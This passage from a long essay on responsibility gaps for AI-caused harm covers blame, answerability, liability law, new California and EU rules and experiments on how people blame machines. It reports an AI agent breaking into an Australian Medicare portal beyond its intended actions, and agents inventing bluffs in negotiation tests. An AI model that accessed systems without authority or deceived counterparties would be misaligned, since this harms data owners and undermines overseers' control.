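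Sparrow has a better answer. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents, but thinks an occasional death for which nobody is responsible is different from a weapon that typically causes such deaths. If hospitals handed most of their decisions to programs, deaths for which nobody is responsible might become typical there too. Whether that would be bad depends on why it happened. If a better dosing program killed one patient a year, where nurses' mistakes used to kill eight, it would be perverse to go back to the nurses so that someone could be blamed for more of the deaths.

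*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". In the overdose case, it matters whether nobody was at fault or somebody was but can't be identified, as might have happened if the company had kept no records.

### Volunteering to answer

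Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call a "blank check". Danaher considers a compulsory version, in which the senior managers of a robotics company would answer for its robots as commanders answer for their troops. He thinks this might make companies more cautious, but he also cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. An American tribunal had Yamashita executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they were doing.

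Agreeing to take the blame doesn't make anyone blameworthy. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son's murder doesn't become a murderer, and a court that accepted her offer would be punishing an innocent woman. Likewise, signing a form accepting punishment for any overdose doesn't make a hospital director blameworthy for one.

Kiener (2025) defends a more modest proposal. He thinks taking responsibility may be a power to change one's own obligations by saying so, much as consent changes what other people may do. The volunteer takes on answerability rather than liability to punishment, and she can do so before or after the harm. This is much more plausible, because people create duties for themselves whenever they make a promise. If the director tells the family, "I will find out what happened and explain it to you," she owes them an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. Trystan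 Goetze similarly argues that people who build autonomous systems should take responsibility for the harm those systems do, because builders are closely connected to what they build, as parents are to their children.

A promise of this kind helps little if the person making it can't keep it. If the director has no access to the company's records, she can offer sympathy but no explanation. The people with the most to hide are also the least likely to volunteer. Kiener's earlier claim that people can be answerable without fault, whether or not they choose to be, therefore matters more here. He calls the result an abundance of responsibility, since many people may have helped to cause a death and had a duty to guard against it. In the overdose case, the developers, the company and the hospital could all owe the family an explanation of their part.

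Danaher later came to think that some gaps are worth having. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that autonomous machines can relieve people of certain terrible decisions. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who will die without it. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even though either choice would have been defensible. Letting a program choose by a rule the hospital has published and debated may spare her that guilt, and neither family loses anything it was entitled to. But the argument applies only where every option involves a serious moral loss. Nobody had to choose between the sedated man and a quiet ward, so the argument gives no reason to welcome a gap after his death.

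### Punishing the machine

Sparrow argues that even when no human deserves punishment, docking a robot's wages, confining it or destroying it would punish it only if it suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. He adds that such a robot would defeat its own purpose. Armies want robots so that they don't have to risk soldiers' lives, but this robot would itself be a soldier whose life was at risk.

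The Gradient's essay replies that a robot could deserve blame without being able to feel pain. Such a robot would act on beliefs and values that it had formed and revised itself, understand criticism, and correct itself through a functional state the essay calls machine guilt. The essay argues that disabling or destroying a guilty robot could serve the same purposes as punishing a person, such as deterring crime, restoring trust, condemning what the offender did and teaching people not to do it. It accepts that treatment that doesn't harm the robot may not strictly be punishment, and calls it "punishment*" instead. If people object that the robot doesn't suffer, and they want suffering for its own sake, the essay argues that this reflects badly on them.

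Punishing* a machine by mistake differs from punishing a person by mistake. Suppose the hospital punishes* the dosing program by erasing it, then discovers that a stuck valve delivered the fatal dose. The hospital would owe the program nothing, and the engineers would just restore a copy. If it had mistakenly sent a nurse to prison, it would owe her an apology and a great deal of money. A nurse who sincerely reformed the morning after a murder would also still deserve punishment, whereas punishing* the program after engineers have fixed it can only send a message to other people. According to the essay, engineers could build robots to correct themselves as soon as someone told them they had done wrong, so nobody would need to punish* them.

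Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, give another reason to describe this as correction. Penalties work on people because people have a lasting aversion to losing freedom or rank. Engineers can build an AI system that responds to penalties, but they can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of the penalties. Schmitz and Bryson regard deleting a harmful program as a take-down, and see little point in saying that it holds the program responsible, just as there is little point in saying that swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

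The legal scholar Ying Hu makes a more cautious case in *Robot Criminals*. Hu would hold a robot criminally liable only if it could make moral decisions, act on its reasons for them and communicate those reasons. Hu thinks that calling such a robot a criminal would censure what it did, might ease its victims' distress and could help to identify guilty humans. Hu insists that it would not absolve manufacturers, trainers or owners.

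The dosing program would not qualify, since it gives no reasons. The ward assistant, the language model that writes notes about the ward's patients, does give reasons, but they may not be the ones that determined what it did, so it may not qualify either. If a future system acted on moral reasons, condemning it would be more than a kind of repair, because it could understand the condemnation and accept or dispute it. For existing systems, most of the benefits that Hu describes come from a public finding about what happened. An inquest could give the family a finding that the man should never have received that dose, and could name the people who ignored the danger, without putting a program on trial.

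### Sinks and crumple zones

Danaher also warns that companies might design robots to attract blame so as to avoid it themselves. Schmitz and Bryson call the result an "ethics sink": a responsibility gap masked by the mistaken belief that something is a moral agent. If the hospital blames "the program" in its report on the overdose and records the program's deletion as the penalty, the case looks closed even though no human has had to answer for the overdose.

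People can also blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and its makers, as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. Schmitz and Bryson apply Elish's warning to officials who are supposed to oversee AI systems that they can neither steer nor check. Sparrow raises a similar problem about fighter pilots who have seconds to act and rely on a computer to tell them which aircraft are hostile.

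Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to confirm every change of dose. If she has twelve patients, and the program adjusts each one's dose every five minutes, she must confirm 144 changes an hour, or one every 25 seconds, on top of her other work. She will soon press the button without looking. When the man dies, her approval of the dose is in the log. The hospital can say that a human was in control throughout, but the button gave her almost no control and made her the obvious person to blame.

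Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI doesn't make such arrangements inevitable, because people design them. They ask public bodies to keep clear and just lines of human accountability, and to ensure that staff who work with a system can verify that it functions correctly. They also want AI kept out of places where it would make a public body less legitimate or less able to look after the long-term public good. Staff can check a system without understanding how it works. For example, if a program highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and see whether it is right.

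This kind of checking is harder on a ward, where a dose may look reasonable and prove fatal an hour later. The nurse would need a breathing monitor that the program couldn't influence, and enough time to respond to it. If she doesn't have both, the hospital shouldn't say she oversees the program or blame her as if she did.

### What answerability can replace

Someone who thinks capability alone should govern the response might welcome much of this. If people so often fail to blame the right party, perhaps they should stop looking for culprits, fix the machines and pay the victims. Danaher expects retribution gaps to give critics of retributive punishment an opportunity to make this argument.

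But if we dropped blame, we would also stop asking whether people deserve their treatment, and that question protects the innocent. Suppose sacking the nurse who pressed the button would calm the public and make staff at other hospitals more vigilant. If only the effects matter, there may be nothing wrong with ruining her career. Anyone who objects that she did nothing to deserve it is using the idea of blameworthiness.

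Answerability works well where nobody was at fault. The family can demand an explanation, money, a safer program and perhaps the kind of apology that Kiener's careful lorry driver owes, and it is hard to think of anything else they are owed. Answerability works less well if a ward sister warned the developer about deep sedation and the developer released the program anyway. The company could explain everything, pay the same sum and make the same repairs, and the family would still have a complaint. They would want the developer to admit that she knew what might happen to the patient and went ahead.

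Answerability also depends partly on blame. If the company hid its records, the family could resent the concealment even though nobody was at fault for the overdose. And if nobody could ever be blamed for refusing to answer, it is unclear what it would mean for the company to have a duty to answer.

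## How the law treats harm that no one intended

Judges have to decide who pays for a death from an overdose and whether anyone goes to prison for it, even if philosophers still disagree about who is to blame. Judges have also ruled for centuries on deaths caused by things that intended nothing, so their rules help to show how far people can respond to a harm without considering whether a moral agent caused it.

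### Forfeited swords and dangerous animals

Under the old English law of deodand, the owner of an object that caused a death had to give it up to the Crown or pay its value. Holmes reports that the law applied to a tree if a man fell from it and died. He also quotes a rule that if someone killed a person with another man's sword, the owner lost the sword, even though he had done nothing wrong. The hospital would have lost its pump in all three versions of the overdose case.

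Few rules have depended less on agency than the deodand, but it gave the victim's family no right to the money. Parliament abolished it in 1846, after juries had begun to impose large deodands on railway engines. That year Parliament also let families sue over a fatal accident, but only if someone's wrongful act or neglect had caused it. Under that law, the man's family could have sued over the nurse's overdose, but not over a stuck valve that nobody could have prevented.

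The rules on dangerous animals are closer to what a court might want for software. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that lawmakers have generally made the keepers of such animals pay, without attributing intentions to the animals. In American law, a tiger's capability to do harm is typically enough to make its keeper pay for the injuries it causes, however carefully he caged it. Under the traditional judge-made rule, a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that it was unusually dangerous. Many states, including California and Florida, have replaced that rule for dog bites with statutes that make the owner pay even if he had no such warning.

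A court could treat programs the same way. A hospital that let a program control lethal drugs would be like the keeper of a tiger, while one that used a program to order bandages would be like the keeper of a dog. Gervais and Nay note that people choose an AI system's objectives, whereas nobody engineers an animal's aims. That is a good reason to consider the developers' responsibility as well as the hospital's.

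### The overdose in court

The man's family would probably begin by suing for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Courts apply an objective standard, comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, so a developer can't escape liability by proving that she thought the program was safe. Holmes defended this standard with the example of a man born hasty and awkward, whose accidents are as much trouble to his neighbours as anyone else's, even though Heaven may make allowances for him.

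American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, someone is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose scoring the program on patients' breathing as well as on alarms would have cost $600,000 and reduced the expected number of deaths by 0.3. If a court valued a life at $10 million, the benefit would be 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million, so leaving breathing out was negligent. If the change had cost $5 million instead, leaving it out would not have been negligent, and the family would lose.

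Under strict liability, the company would have to pay in both cases. It wouldn't have a financial reason to spend $5 million on a change worth $3 million, but it would bear the cost of the death instead of the family. The company might also respond by selling the program to fewer wards.

Makers of defective products are often strictly liable. The stuck valve is an easy case because it departed from its design, so its maker would have to pay even if the factory had inspected it properly. The program is a harder case because it was exactly as its developers meant it to be. American courts commonly consider a design defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to a negligence test despite the name "strict liability".

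American courts traditionally refused to apply product liability to software because they regarded it as information or a service. Gervais and Nay describe how this is changing. In 2025, for example, a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue a product liability claim over her son's death against the company behind the chatbot he had been using. The judge could examine the chatbot's design without deciding whether it had a mind.

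Prosecutors have a harder task because most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The murderous nurse acted with purpose. A developer who released the program after a ward sister warned her about deep sedation may have been reckless, meaning that she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under the Code, recklessly causing the death would be manslaughter. If she never thought about the risk, a prosecutor would have to show that her failure to consider it was a gross departure from reasonable care. Ordinary carelessness would be enough to make her company pay damages, but not to convict her of homicide.

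### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if companies are liable only when someone meant to do harm, they could avoid liability by using programs that have no intentions. They propose treating AI programs as agents that act on behalf of people, create risks for others and have no intentions of their own.

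Existing law has two ways of handling harm that no one intended. One is to treat a person as if they had intended it. In American injury law, for example, a person who knows that an act is substantially certain to cause a result counts as having desired that result. The other is to apply an objective standard, as courts do for negligence. Courts also do this for contracts, where a person who signs as a joke can be bound if the other side reasonably took him seriously.

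Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a rule for humans requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the rule for humans is stricter than reasonableness, they would keep it. A company that used a program to manage its clients' savings would therefore owe them the same very high standard of care as a human trustee.

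Ayres and Balkin would treat programs differently from people because subjective standards protect human liberty. An American politician who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. Without that protection, people might keep quiet about politicians for fear of making an honest mistake. In 2023 the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for requiring prosecutors in cases about online threats to prove something about the defendant's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

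This is persuasive about the program, but people pay the damages, and they can be frightened. If a company were liable whenever its chatbot carelessly made a false statement about a politician, it might stop the chatbot from discussing politicians' misconduct, and readers would lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a malicious liar just because people want to hear what he says. They are right, but a cautious company would also suppress accurate answers. Their proposal partly addresses this problem by requiring only reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones.

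The proposal is also ambiguous about cases where everyone was careful. Ayres and Balkin say that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human. Employers ordinarily have to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if they hired and supervised her properly. A nurse who sedated patients heavily to keep a ward quiet would be careless, so her hospital would have to pay. If a program does the same thing, the hospital should have to pay too, however carefully it chose the program.

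But in their main example, where a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the model to a defectively designed product and hold its designers liable only for negligence. By that test, the family would get nothing if the developers had been careful. The comparison with an employee suits the overdose better, because the hospital put the program in a nurse's place and the man had no say in that.

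On that comparison, the family might even win damages from the hospital more easily than if the nurse had murdered him. Employers are generally liable only for what employees do in the course of their work, and a court might find that she killed him for private reasons. A program has no private reasons, so the hospital couldn't use this defence.

Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law, but they apply their proposal only to defamation and copyright. Extending it to murder would be alarming. A developer could be convicted of murder and lose her liberty for a mistake if the prosecutor only had to show that she had acted unreasonably.

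### Intent without a mind, and duties without rights

Gervais and Nay go further and would let courts describe some of what AI systems do as intentional. They argue that judges and juries infer intent from conduct, so a finding of intent has never been simply a report of what goes on in someone's head. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company. Some courts have combined what several employees knew. In the earlier example, three competent teams each held part of the information that could have prevented the man's death, and a court that combined it could find that the company knew of the danger.

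The article reports two experiments on whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of purpose. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers' software introduced obstacles such as missing files and blocked permissions. In 50 trials it never switched to a different objective, though it sometimes gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences, and they invented budget limits and costs without being told to bluff.

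The experiments are weak evidence that these agents have anything like human intentions. An agent with one assigned task and no other interests has little reason to change its goal. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, also designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with little human guidance. But Gervais and Nay mainly want to show what companies can be expected to know. If agents regularly work around obstacles or bluff in tests, a company that deploys one in a hospital or a bank will find it harder to say that such behaviour was unimaginable. A company that avoids testing its system so that it won't discover the danger might be treated as if it knew about it.

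They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how far it chose its own methods
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was

The first two are plausible signs of purpose. The fourth is not, because a machine doesn't become more purposeful when its makers can't explain it. Their inability to explain it is a better reason to make the company prove it wasn't careless, since the company, not the family, controls the records.

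Gervais and Nay always assign the resulting liability to people or companies. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would give legal duties to the AI agents themselves. They propose a category of "legal actor" for something that can act and has duties but may have no rights. They argue that although we blame the stabber and not the knife, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to, and if it could tell that someone was about to use it for murder.

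A legal actor in this sense has to be able to work out what the law requires and change its behaviour accordingly. It doesn't have to be a moral agent, so it may not deserve blame when it fails. The dosing program can't read a statute, so it wouldn't qualify. The ward assistant might, since it could recognise that a dose would be unlawful and refuse to give it.

Many legal duties refer to states of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to apply them to machines. A court might assume that an agent knew any information it had received, or treat its written reasoning as evidence of its plans. The second method needs caution because an agent's stated reasons may not be the ones it acted on. Lawmakers could also define separate offences for AI agents and leave out the mental element. An agent could then commit the AI version of fraud by making a false statement to get someone's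 money in circumstances where a reasonable person would have expected the harm.

The asterisk would be harmless if it were used only to tell engineers what to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want developers to build agents that refuse unlawful orders, especially in government, where legal immunities can make it hard to sue anyone afterwards. But a duty on the agent can't compensate a victim, because the agent owns nothing, so someone else still has to be liable.

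### Whether to make the machine a legal person

That might change if the agent could own property. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually have the status of "electronic persons". Leibo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart. They think a society could give an AI system only the parts that solve a practical problem, such as having no one to sanction when a contract goes wrong, without first deciding whether the system is conscious.

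The law already separates rights from duties to some extent. Young children have legal rights but fewer duties than adults. But in 2014 a New York court refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a legal person, partly because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties, possibly without any rights. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for this is slavery, which they reject as a model. They leave open whether some AI systems will have interests that deserve protection.

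Gervais and Nay reply that existing rules can do everything useful that personhood would do. They fear that personhood would shift responsibility away from people who still have meaningful control. Suppose the company turned the dosing program into a legal person with $50,000 in the bank, and a court awarded the man's family $2 million. If the family could sue only the program, they would recover 2.5% of the award. A law could require the program to carry insurance, but it could just as easily require the company to do so.

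It is also unclear which program would be the legal person. A thousand hospitals might each run a copy, and engineers could replace all of them overnight with a new version that might not owe the old one's debts. A nurse can't escape a debt this way. Personhood may some day be important for the machines' sake, if any can suffer, but it seems a poor way to compensate the people they harm.

### The new rules in California and Europe

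California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars these defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes one bad excuse without making careful companies liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. The company that made the dosing program couldn't defend itself by saying that the program chose the dose on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the danger. That point about foresight is the more important part of Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap.

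The European Union has gone further for people injured by products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products put on the market after that date. It expressly includes software, so a European family would not have to argue that a dosing program is a product. The family would have to prove that the program was defective and caused the death, but not that anyone was careless.

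A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's lift manufacturer could no longer defend itself by arguing that the lifts had changed their own settings.

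The directive also helps families who can't inspect the software. Once they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, families may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

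Companies keep one defence that resembles a claim of innocence. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so it isn't enough that the developer itself never thought of the danger. But if no expert could have found the defect, the family might still bear the loss.

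The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. The product rules don't fully replace it. They compensate only individuals, for death, injury and certain damage to property or data, so they would not help a government whose website an AI agent had broken into.

### The Medicare portal

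On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

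Nobody seems to have intended the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. The government asked a task force to consider whether anyone had, whether existing law was adequate, and whether to refer the matter to the police.

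Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who gains unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence if they intended to get access and knew they had no authority. A human researcher who got into the portal as the agent did could well have met both conditions. The agent is not a person in law, and the people at OpenAI apparently didn't know what it was doing. A prosecutor could try to show that the company itself was at fault, because the Code lets courts attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But giving an agent a research question and failing to restrain it falls short of encouraging it to hack.

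OpenAI's later conduct is much easier to assess, because people decided how and when to report the incident, whatever was going on inside the agent in June. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age, but the company didn't notify the government until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had needed time to validate and investigate the facts. By 29 September it had apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

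On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a fixed time. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a reporting law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A reporting duty would avoid the question of intent because it would apply to what a company does after it learns of an incident.

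The review also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Under Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, a company can similarly be guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. But the person who pays the bribe must still have a guilty mind. Nobody would need a guilty mind under the Australian offence if it depended only on what the model did and what precautions the company took.

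Much remains undecided. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no starting date, and the government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* notes that the government has not yet said how much a company would have to know or how negligent it would have to be. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the June incident, which Albanese described as minor. Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November revealed more about the delays. To punish the intrusion itself, a government would still need an offence that covered it.

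### When courts still need a guilty mind

A failure-to-prevent offence would test how far criminal law can punish people without a guilty mind. Legislatures already punish some breaches of safety rules without proof of intention, usually with fines. Courts are more reluctant when the offence carries the stigma of an ordinary crime. The defendant in *Morissette v. United States* (1952) had collected spent bomb casings from an air force range and sold them for scrap, believing the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for stealing government property because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he meant to steal.

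The government lost the same casings whether he had stolen them or taken them by honest mistake. If the only aim had been to recover their value, his beliefs would have been irrelevant. His beliefs mattered because the court was deciding whether to call him a thief and punish him as one.

Gervais and Nay would keep criminal law as a last resort and aim it at human decisions, such as recklessly releasing a dangerous system. They also suggest endangerment offences, which punish people for knowingly creating an unjustifiable risk even if no harm follows. Under such a law, a prosecutor would not have to wait for a patient to die before charging the developer who ignored the ward sister's warning. The prosecutor would have to prove what the developer knew about the risk, but not that the program had any knowledge or intent.

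Convicting a company without proof of a guilty mind is easier to justify than convicting a person that way. A company can't go to prison, and a fine for failing to take reasonable precautions is similar to a penalty that a safety regulator might impose. A developer could go to prison for years. Ayres and Balkin argue for ignoring a program's state of mind because the program has no liberty to protect. The developer does, so the same reasoning supports paying close attention to her state of mind. If the ward sister's email had gone straight to a spam folder and the developer had never seen it, the company might still owe the family $2 million, but the developer should not go to prison for disregarding the email.

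## How people judge harm done by machines

If prosecutors charged the developer over the man's death, a jury might decide her case, and jurors have their own ideas about who deserves blame when a machine kills someone. Psychologists study these ideas by describing the same harm to different groups of people, telling some groups that a person caused it and others that a machine did.

People's judgments can't show whether a machine is a moral agent or whether outrage at it is warranted. A stuck valve would have no duties even if nine people in ten resented it. But experiments can suggest what would happen if a society treated harm by machines as no one's wrongdoing, such as whether people would protest less or cheat more. Both sides of the dispute cite the experiments for that reason.

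### Outrage at discrimination

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told 770 Americans about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. Half read that a human resources specialist had rated women lower than men when screening applications, and half read that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm.

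The effect size was 0.42, measured as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the specialist would be more outraged about 62% of the time.

Among the first 240 participants, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the researchers recruited more. They also found the difference in five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination. The effect size ranged from 0.80 among 122 people to 0.26 among 1,503 people in the UK, and the estimate from the larger sample is probably more accurate.

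Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. To test this explanation, the researchers told some people about the algorithm's makers. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 when the makers were known for treating women badly and 4.96 when they were known for treating women well, compared with 5.85 for a human who discriminated. But in another experiment, describing the algorithm as humanlike made people think it was more prejudiced without making them more outraged, so perceived prejudice can't be the whole explanation.

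Someone who puts outcomes first can point out that the rejected women lost the same chance of a job in every version. If people protest less about an algorithm, which can reject far more applicants than any specialist, their outrage is a poor guide to which harms most need stopping. Someone who thinks moral agency matters can reply that people were responding to apparent ill will, as Strawson would expect, and that they considered the makers behind the algorithm. Both sides should be troubled that people were less outraged when the makers had a good reputation, even though the harm was the same.

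It is less clear that companies escape blame by using algorithms. In one experiment by Bigman and colleagues, people were more outraged at a company for screening applicants with an algorithm than with a specialist, even before they heard of any discrimination. After they heard of it, outrage at the company averaged 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist, a difference that could be due to chance. In other experiments, people judged the company slightly less negatively, and were less likely to find the company legally liable, when an algorithm had discriminated. The 155 Norwegian technology workers in another sample were a little less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, but showed no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, investigate and hire more women.

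People may also object less when a machine decides against them. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people who receive an unfavourable decision tend to think it fairer, and react less negatively, if it comes from an AI system. An applicant who assumes that a program had a good reason to reject her is unlikely to ask for an investigation.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports contrary evidence. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This was only a conference poster, but Bigman's co-authorship makes it harder to dismiss.

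### Accidents and physical harm

Discrimination may be a special case, because people object to it largely for the bad motive behind it. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) covered a wider range of harms. The study randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing, with 150 to 200 people for each version of a scenario. People tended to judge the human more harshly in scenarios about unfairness, but the machine more harshly in scenarios about physical injury. People's weaker outrage at a sexist algorithm is therefore not good evidence that they would be less upset by the program's overdose than by a nurse's.

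Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains that in the researchers' statistical model, judgments of machines depend mostly on how much harm people perceive, while judgments of humans depend on harm multiplied by intention.

Suppose people rate the harm of the overdose at 10 and multiply it by a nurse's intention, rated from 0 to 1. The murderous nurse would score 10 × 1 = 10, and a nurse misled by a mislabelled bag might score 10 × 0.1 = 1. If people judged machines only by harm and gave it half weight, the program would score 5. They would condemn it less than the murderer but much more than the mistaken nurse, although she meant no more harm than it did. Real judgments fit this pattern less neatly, because the intentions people perceived explained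 most of the difference in the unfairness scenarios, but not why they judged machines more harshly for physical injuries.

The finding that people judge machines by outcomes at most partly supports the capability argument, because judging by outcomes should mean treating equal harms equally, and these people excused a human's accident more readily than a machine's. A dosing program might therefore provoke more anger than nurses' mistakes even if it killed fewer patients. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that this kind of bias could lead people to reject a diagnostic tool that makes fewer errors than doctors.

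The different standards do show that people see machines and humans as different kinds of things, as people who think agency matters can point out, but this doesn't justify being harsher on the machine. Hidalgo and his co-authors say they are describing how people judge machines, not how people should judge them.

### Blame for the same choice

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues gave people a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot sees a train with no brakes heading for a wall, and the crash will kill the four miners aboard. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill a miner working there. As Hidalgo and colleagues describe the results, people blamed the human for switching the train and the robot for not switching it.

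This seems to support the view that moral constraints bind only agents. But when Hidalgo's team repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. The case is also a poor test of moral constraints, because it resembles the side track case rather than the footbridge case.

More recent experiments asked about systems closer to current AI agents. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people in the UK and the US read about a human and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts. The experiments varied who chose the goal and who chose the method, then swapped the two roles. The table gives the average blame from 0 to 100. The effect size is the difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the spread of those differences.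 The first three rows come from an experiment with about 160 people, and the last two come from a second experiment with another 160.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Human asked the AI for money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
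| AI told the human to hack banks | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asked the human for money, and the human chose to hack banks | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

When the AI itself chose the crime, people blamed it heavily, but less than a human who made the same choice (74 versus 94). When a human and an AI were both knowingly involved, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an instruction.

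A score of 74 is hard to interpret. Some participants may have resented the AI, while others may have blamed it as they would blame faulty brakes for a crash. None of the stories involved a simple mechanical failure, so we can't compare the AI's score with one for faulty brakes. The scores show that people don't need a human culprit to assign blame, but not that they regard the AI as a wrongdoer.

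A further experiment added the developer. In one version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the losses as the AI. They rated the user lower than people had in the version without a developer, but rated the AI about the same. This is some evidence against the fear that the public won't hold developers responsible once a machine acts on its own.

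Participants blamed the developer about as much for skipping the tests as for finding the danger and releasing the system anyway. If jurors thought the same way, they might judge a developer who ignored a ward sister's warning no more harshly than one who never looked for problems. But the user ordered the hacking only in the story where the developer knew of the danger, so participants may have shifted some of the blame to the user, who was clearly at fault.

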